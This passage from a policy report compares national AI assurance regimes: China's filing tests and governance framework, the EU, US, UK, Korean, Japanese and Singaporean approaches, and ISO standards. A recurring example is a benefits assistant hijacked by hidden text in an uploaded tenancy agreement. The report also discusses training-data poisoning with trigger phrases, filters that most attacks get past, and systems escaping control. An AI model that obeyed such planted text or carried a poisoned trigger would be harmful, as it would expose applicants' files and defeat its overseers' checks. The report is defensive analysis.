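| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of listed content |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
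| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The limit on sources and the 90% pass mark are in the standard's main requirements. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

The standard lists 31 types of content. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism and violence. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, concern sensitive services such as medical information, and the training data tests don't cover them.

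The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 types and at least 20 on each of the others. A company must therefore write at least 850 questions about core values and discrimination, but could write as few as 40 about accuracy and helpfulness, which matter most to someone waiting for a benefits decision.

A model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That doesn't mean one in ten everyday answers would be bad, because the questions target the listed risks and the test uses the model's raw answers, before any filtering. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would pass a single test of 1,000 questions by chance about one time in six.

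The paired refusal tests are a good idea, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and health. But this test counts only refusals, so an evasive answer would pass.

The companies also write their own test questions, so two companies that both report 95% may have used tests of very different difficulty. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model during training, and it doesn't require different questions for the final test. A company could therefore train its model on the same questions it later uses to test it.

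### How the standard checks for attacks

None of these pass marks measures resistance to an attacker. The standard requires companies to look for backdoors and to monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, but assessors check these requirements mainly by reading documents. For backdoors, they look for a detection method and records of its use, and for malicious inputs, they look for a monitoring system, a detection method and logs.

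An assessor wouldn't have to test the system by uploading the landlord's doctored tenancy agreement. A company could meet the requirement on malicious inputs with one of the filters that let through more than 90% of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, as long as it kept proper logs.

The data tests would probably also miss the kind of poisoning Souly and colleagues studied. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the poisoned documents were about as long as the others, a random check of 4,000 documents would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The software check would scan about 25 of them if it covered a tenth of the data, but it only detects listed content, and the list doesn't include trigger phrases followed by gibberish.

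CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, acknowledging this gap. He says China still lacks regular specialist testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails.

### Three versions of the governance framework

The standards committee TC260, which manages GB/T 45654, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 13 risks inherent in the technology and 13 that come from its application. The inherent risks arise in models (such as poor explainability and adversarial attacks), data (such as poisoning) and the surrounding systems (such as flawed toolkits and interrupted chip supplies). The application risks include leaks, AI-assisted hacking, weapons, propaganda, discrimination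 and loss of human control.

The two groups separate risks by where they arise, whether or not anyone intends harm. A dataset that an attacker has poisoned is an inherent risk, while a caseworker who pastes confidential files into a public chatbot creates an application risk without meaning any harm.

Version 2.0, from 2025, kept both groups of risks and added a third for AI's wider effects on society, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The new group includes effects on jobs and ethics. Version 1.0 had listed ethical risks under application.

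Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, consider the treatment of openly available models an important change. Version 1.0's list of application risks already included flaws passing from a model to products built on it. Version 2.0 discussed this risk in more depth and added that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it is little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. On applications, version 2.0 also gave more detail about weapons knowledge and suggested emergency "circuit breakers" for systems that escape control.

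Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. By this method, an assistant that decides claims for a whole country should receive a higher grade than one that drafts letters for a single town.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports the release of the current version, 3.0, on 14 September. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three groups and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. In the television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says version 3.0 lists agents and robots separately because their actions now affect the physical world.

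Wen also calls the framework a yardstick that regulators can use even though it isn't compulsory. Earlier versions led to standards quickly. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and some of the planned labelling standards later took effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a risk-grading standard. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

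### How engineering enters policy

The Cybersecurity Law supports companies, universities and research institutes in helping to write standards. More than 40 organisations drafted GB/T 45654, including Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, Fudan University and Qihoo. Qihoo, part of the security company 360, had examined machine-learning frameworks for vulnerabilities. The standard requires audits of such frameworks, although the list of drafters doesn't show who proposed that requirement.

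The endogenous security school has influenced vocabulary more than requirements. The framework's Chinese heading for inherent risks, 内生安全风险, contains the school's term, but none of version 1.0's technical measures for those risks involves running differently built models side by side. The backups of models and data that GB/T 45654 requires help a company recover after a failure, but they don't provide DHR's comparison of models' answers.

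The 5G network trial and the tests on connected vehicles show that Chinese organisations are willing to try the school's DHR architecture, but they don't show that a provider needs it to file an AI service. The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law supports "innovative approaches" to managing cybersecurity, which could help the school obtain funding but doesn't make DHR a requirement.

The AI-45° Law is also a research proposal, despite its name. Shanghai AI Laboratory set it out in the position paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that safety should keep pace with capability, so that AI develops along the 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. The paper also describes three layers of work: roughly aligning models with human values, letting people inspect and correct what models do, and building systems that can reflect on their own behaviour.

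The line is hard to use because safety and capability have no common unit. Suppose a new version of the benefits assistant completes 20% more claims and follows half as many hidden instructions. Whether it is above or below the line depends on how someone scales the axes. Regulators would first have to agree on tests for both, and those tests would then matter more than the line.

The proposal resembles official policy, perhaps because policy influenced the research. The 2023 measures already called for equal emphasis on development and security. Wang Yingchun, one of the paper's authors, appears to be the person of that name among the main drafters of GB/T 45654, which would give the laboratory a way to influence standards. But the standard contains no test based on the AI-45° Law.

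### Does filing make services more trustworthy?

The best argument for filing is that it makes companies, from obscure start-ups to Baidu, screen their data, test their models and appoint monitoring staff before the public can use their services. GB/T 45654 also specifies how many test questions to ask and how many bad answers are allowed, so companies know what to prepare and officials can check the results. Users can identify the model they are using from its filing number.

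The checks are less consistent than they look from the numbers, because each company writes its own questions. Enforcement also differs by region, according to Xinhua. Beijing authorities have told platforms to improve their detection of banned material, while Shanghai authorities have pushed for internal audits. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who worked on GB/T 45654 doubt that officials can enforce its stricter demands while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

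Critics also object that filing mixes security with political control. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Recent enforcement fits that description only partly. In a campaign that Xinhua reported in September 2026, authorities removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. The targets included false information, impersonation and harm to children, which many governments try to prevent. But the campaign was about content, and its figures don't show whether any service became harder to attack.

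A single filing number covers very different properties, which is a problem for assurance. A model might refuse to answer every forbidden political question and still follow instructions hidden in a tenancy agreement. The word *anquan* makes this easier to overlook because it can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters' English title for GB/T 45654 uses "security", while the Georgetown translators chose "safety" because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

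Outsiders can't check how well the system works. The CAC's notice gives the number of completed filings but omits test scores and the number of failed applications. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because companies could otherwise train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify withholding overall pass rates or the number of rejected applications.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says, in the same article that quotes Wang, which CNR republished from the state broadcaster CCTV, that China is combining companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks could address several of these weaknesses if officials used their own unpublished questions and included attackers who adapt to each service's defences. If the CAC then published the attack success rates, the benefits office could compare how well filed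 models resist attacks, which is what it most needs to know.

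## How do the national approaches compare?

The EU, the United States and Britain don't require makers to publish attack success rates either, so the benefits office would have trouble finding them there. Otherwise the four approaches have little in common. General laws, such as those on privacy, apply alongside the rules in this table.

| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom | China |
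|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Nominally voluntary for most companies; binding for federal agencies and under some state laws | Voluntary | Binding for public generative AI services |
| Object of assessment | The whole high-risk system and the maker's quality management | The most capable models, and federal agencies' own systems | The most capable models, and other systems if their makers choose | A service's training data, answers and safeguards |
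| Time of assessment | Before use, and after a substantial modification | Before release or use | Usually before a model's release | Before launch, and after important updates |
| Assessor | Usually the maker; an outside body for some biometrics and regulated products | The NSA for models, and agencies for their own systems | The AI Security Institute for models; the maker or a hired assessor for systems | The company, followed by official review |
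| Evidence | A technical file covering accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Classified hacking tests; agencies' own tests and impact assessments | The institute's tests; nothing compulsory for systems | Samples of data and answers with pass marks; records of defences against attack |
| Publication | An entry in an EU database, but not the full file | Very little from the federal tests; large developers' safety frameworks in California | Some of the institute's findings | Names and numbers of filed services, but no scores |
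| Consequence of failure | Fines or removal from the market | Perhaps a limited release; fines or lawsuits in some states | Nothing automatic | No filing number, and possible penalties |

### The differences that matter most

For the benefits office, the approaches differ most in how much of the assistant anyone has to examine. Only the EU will require every maker of such an assistant to test and document the whole system, including the database and letter-sending function that hidden text can exploit. Neither the rules for US federal agencies nor ETSI's specification legally binds a local benefits office in Ohio or Leeds.

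The EU, China and the United States differ in who can stop a launch. The EU's law looks the strictest, yet it lets the office approve its own assistant. A Chinese company must complete its filing before opening a chatbot to the public. The US government claims no power to license models, but the events of June 2026 suggest it can hold one back.

Approval in advance protects people only if the reviewer looks for the right problem. China's pass marks cover forbidden content and refusals, and the American tests cover hacking ability. The EU's assessment at least covers the right problem, although makers assess their own systems.

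The approaches also differ in how much they will make public about failures. The European Union's July amendments require its AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches, including the companies' names and any penalties. If a company defies an order, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers cover only systems the office supervises, such as an assistant sold by the same company that made its model. A buyer could still learn of a proven breach involving one of these systems, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified.

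### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act follows the EU's pattern but imposes much lighter duties. It took full effect on 22 January 2026, and Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first general AI law in the world to do so. The act places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025). The benefits assistant therefore seems to count as high-impact.

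In South Korea, a company that provides high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, a way to explain results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records. The list doesn't include resistance to attack. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, notes that companies need only "endeavour" to have such systems inspected and certified in advance. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

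South Korea is unlikely to fine companies under its AI law for now. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the science ministry is delaying most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry is aiming for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

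The ministry's guidelines also narrow the law. Park reports that they cover eligibility decisions only in certain fully automated public services. A Korean office could therefore take its assistant out of the high-impact category by having a caseworker decide each claim, which wouldn't work in the EU. This may encourage human review, but it could also lead offices to add a caseworker who approves whatever the assistant recommends.

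Park mainly criticises the law for protecting the wrong people. Most of its duties protect "users", and the ministry counts an organisation that deploys AI as a user. If a company sold the assistant to the benefits office, the law would mainly protect the office from the company. The applicant who loses money would be an "affected person", protected only by an impact assessment that companies must "endeavour" to carry out. A presidential council has called for amendments to fix such flaws.

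An office that built its own assistant might not be covered by South Korea's AI Basic Act at all. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned at a seminar on 16 November that a lender that screens applicants with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so doesn't have to tell applicants about the AI. Kang doesn't endorse this reading but wants lawmakers to rule it out. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said the law doesn't deal adequately with compensation or with how developers and operators should share responsibility. Jeong wants records detailed enough to reconstruct an accident, but also wants the government to study the effects of any new rule before adopting it.

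Japan's 2025 AI promotion law is closer to the British approach. Park describes it as "soft law" that relies on official guidance, cooperation and international norms rather than penalties. Unlike Britain, Japan has put this approach into a statute.

Singapore also resembles Britain. It continues to favour voluntary governance and testing, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In 2024 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems that, like ETSI's specification, cover everything from design to disposal. In October 2025 the agency asked for comments on an addendum about agents. The addendum fits the benefits office's problem better than a test of a model alone would, but the office would have no legal duty to follow it.

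### What ISO standards can show

A company can use the same credential, certification to ISO/IEC 42001, in most of these countries. In December 2023, two international standards organisations published this standard for managing AI responsibly. It requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private auditors check this and issue the certificates, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. CEPA lists Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the holders, though a certificate may cover only part of a company's AI work.

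The certificate is evidence about an organisation's management process. An auditor might confirm that the benefits office's provider has a procedure for reports of prompt injection and a manager in charge of it, but wouldn't have to measure how often attacks using hidden text succeed. According to CEPA, the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

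NTIA, which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, says some standards explain how to measure a risk without setting a limit on it. These standards stay useful as technology changes, but following one doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so NTIA concludes that separate laws or regulations have to set the limits.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 27090, deals directly with security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October. According to a consultancy's summary, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what it could cause, and how to detect and limit it. It also maps attacks to the stages of a system's life.

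The standard is guidance and sets no pass mark, so a company could follow it and still have a weak product. According to the summary, it largely ignores accidents and insider threats. It covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks by them, so it would have done little to help OpenAI prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

Official mappings between frameworks can reduce repeated work. NIST's website has "crosswalks" that match its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's guidelines for businesses. These frameworks overlap partly because they have common sources. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* notes that NIST drew heavily on ISO's work on risk management. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026) offers similar help for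 conventional security.

A crosswalk shows that two clauses concern the same subject, but it doesn't oblige one country to accept evidence that satisfied another. That would require mutual recognition. The AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to act as notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country, but they must still apply EU requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's quality management standard, EN 18286, overlap but are not interchangeable. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both and warns that small ones may struggle with the cost.

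### Selling the assistant in all four markets

Suppose a company turns the benefits office's assistant, with its CaMeL design, into a product and sells it in all four markets. Some of its evidence would remain valid everywhere:

| Evidence | Can the company reuse it? | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the design, and review of the interpreter's code | Yes | Translations and local forms |
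| Tests in which an attacker controls the quarantined model's answers | Yes, while the code and policies stay the same | Checks of each customer's database permissions |
| Attacks on the model itself | Only for the same version of the same model | Tests in each language, and of any replacement model |
| Accuracy on 3,000 past claims | No | A sample from each country's benefits system |
| Trial of caseworkers' approvals | No | A trial in each office |
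| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, as a commercial credential | Proof that quality management meets the AI Act's Article 17 |
| Official documents | No | An EU declaration and registration; an impact assessment for a US federal customer; whatever a British buyer's contract demands; perhaps local registration in China |

China would probably require the most new evidence about the model. If the assistant answered applicants on a public website, it would need a model that had been filed in China, so a company that rented an American model would have to replace it. All results that depended on the old model, including those for accuracy and resistance to hidden text, would then be out of date. If the company trained its own model for the Chinese service, it would also have to run the content and refusal tests.

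The tests of the interpreter would still be valid after the change. They assume that an attacker already controls what the quarantined model returns, so it doesn't matter which model that is. The company would still have to check that the new planning model writes usable programs, but it wouldn't have to prove again that hidden text can't add a step to them.

This gives companies a commercial reason to prefer guards made of ordinary software, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer for engineering reasons. A company that relies on a model's training to resist attacks has to repeat its tests with every update and in every language, but it can often reuse its evidence if it relies on a fixed rule about database access instead. No such rule can show that an assistant understands Chinese pay slips or British tenancy agreements, so the company still has to test for that, whichever framework it chooses.

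### Do the frameworks make systems safer?

To show that a framework works, a government would have to compare incidents or attack success rates between organisations that follow it and similar ones that don't. The better-known figures, such as Ekeh's scores and China's count of filings, don't make that comparison. Britain's institute found that some models' safeguards now take longer to defeat, but without a comparison group it couldn't show whether a framework was the reason.

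Lupo and colleagues distinguish whether a control exists from whether it is adequate for the risk, works in practice and is affordable to maintain. Documents can easily show that a control exists, but showing that it works takes evidence from the running system. They compared only the design of the frameworks, not whether organisations that used them had fewer failures.

Most of the national rules are also too new to have much of a record. The EU's high-risk duties haven't started, Korea is delaying most fines, and the American demand for incident reports dates from October. China's filing system has run since 2023, so it would be the best candidate for a study if the regulator published its results.

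Simple comparisons over time could mislead. Models that operate a computer became much more resistant to prompt injection during 2026, and any law that took effect that year might seem to have caused the improvement. Incident counts could instead make a law look ineffective. A new reporting duty should increase the number of incidents on record even if systems are getting safer, because companies will disclose cases they would once have kept private.

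A fairer test would use the same attacks on everyone. A government could help 50 randomly chosen benefits offices follow ETSI's specification, leave 50 others until the following year, and hire testers to upload documents with hidden text to all 100. Random choice matters because offices that volunteer may already be more careful. The EU could also compare public bodies' older systems with new ones, since the older systems have more time to comply, but this would be less convincing than a random trial because older systems may be weaker for other reasons.

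### Do providers now set their own standards?

Without outside results, a regulator often has little to rely on except the provider's own documents. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that providers are now setting the standards they are judged by, because official standards are late or missing. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes this in the EU to legislators' decision to leave the details to standards organisations.

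In the meantime, somebody has to decide what is good enough. If the benefits office accepted one wrong award in 1,000 and applicants later sued, a court would look in the office's file for the error rate it had considered acceptable. With no published limit to compare that rate with, the court could end up treating it as the legal standard.

Just Security blames this partly on a gap between engineers, who think about how systems fail and how to test them, and lawyers, who think about who is responsible and how people can challenge a decision. Few people know both fields well. The AI Act, for example, requires both human oversight and accuracy, but it doesn't settle what to do if people can't effectively oversee the most accurate system. Underfunded standards bodies and companies' interest in loose wording make the gap harder to close.

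The United States and Canada have the same problem. American law bans hiring practices that unjustifiably disadvantage people by race or sex, and federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to measure this for pencil-and-paper tests. No equivalent guidelines exist for AI hiring tools, so employers rely on their own documents. In Canada, a proposed AI law failed in 2025 after critics complained that they couldn't judge it because the government planned to write the requirements later.

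Just Security suggests asking whether a rule lets a regulator judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The AI Act fails this test on resistance to attack until its cybersecurity standard arrives, and may still fail afterwards if the standard is vague. California fails in part, because it holds companies to safety frameworks that they write themselves. China passes in part, because it limits the share of bad answers but lets companies write the test questions and so control how difficult they are.

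The NSA's benchmark takes the decision away from providers because the government runs the test, but only the government knows what counts as a good result. Abdu and Jacobs object in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* that American policy treats evaluations as if they were standards, which are supposed to come from deliberation and consensus. Giving the decision to the government therefore doesn't guarantee the public a say in it.

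The charge is largely right about resistance to attack, but that is no reason for providers to stay out of the process. They know their systems best, and a regulator that ignored them could easily write a useless test. As Just Security concedes, providers that act first also risk having a court reject the standard they chose. The lateness of official standards is only part of the problem, because companies' experts help write those too.

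Just Security argues, less convincingly, that a published limit on errors or a standard for human review could have forced a correction in the Dutch benefits scandal before the harm built up. That is plausible, but officials would still have had to measure the errors honestly and act on them. Dobbe's account of the scandal also points to other causes.

Regulators may be able to close part of the gap without agreeing on an acceptable percentage. They could require that hidden text in one applicant's document never causes the assistant to fetch another applicant's file, even when the assessor controls all of the quarantined model's output. The benefits office would have no say in what counts as a pass, and regulators wouldn't have to rewrite the requirement each time someone built a better attack tool. The requirement would cover only what ordinary software can enforce, so regulators would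 still have to decide how many wrong awards are acceptable.
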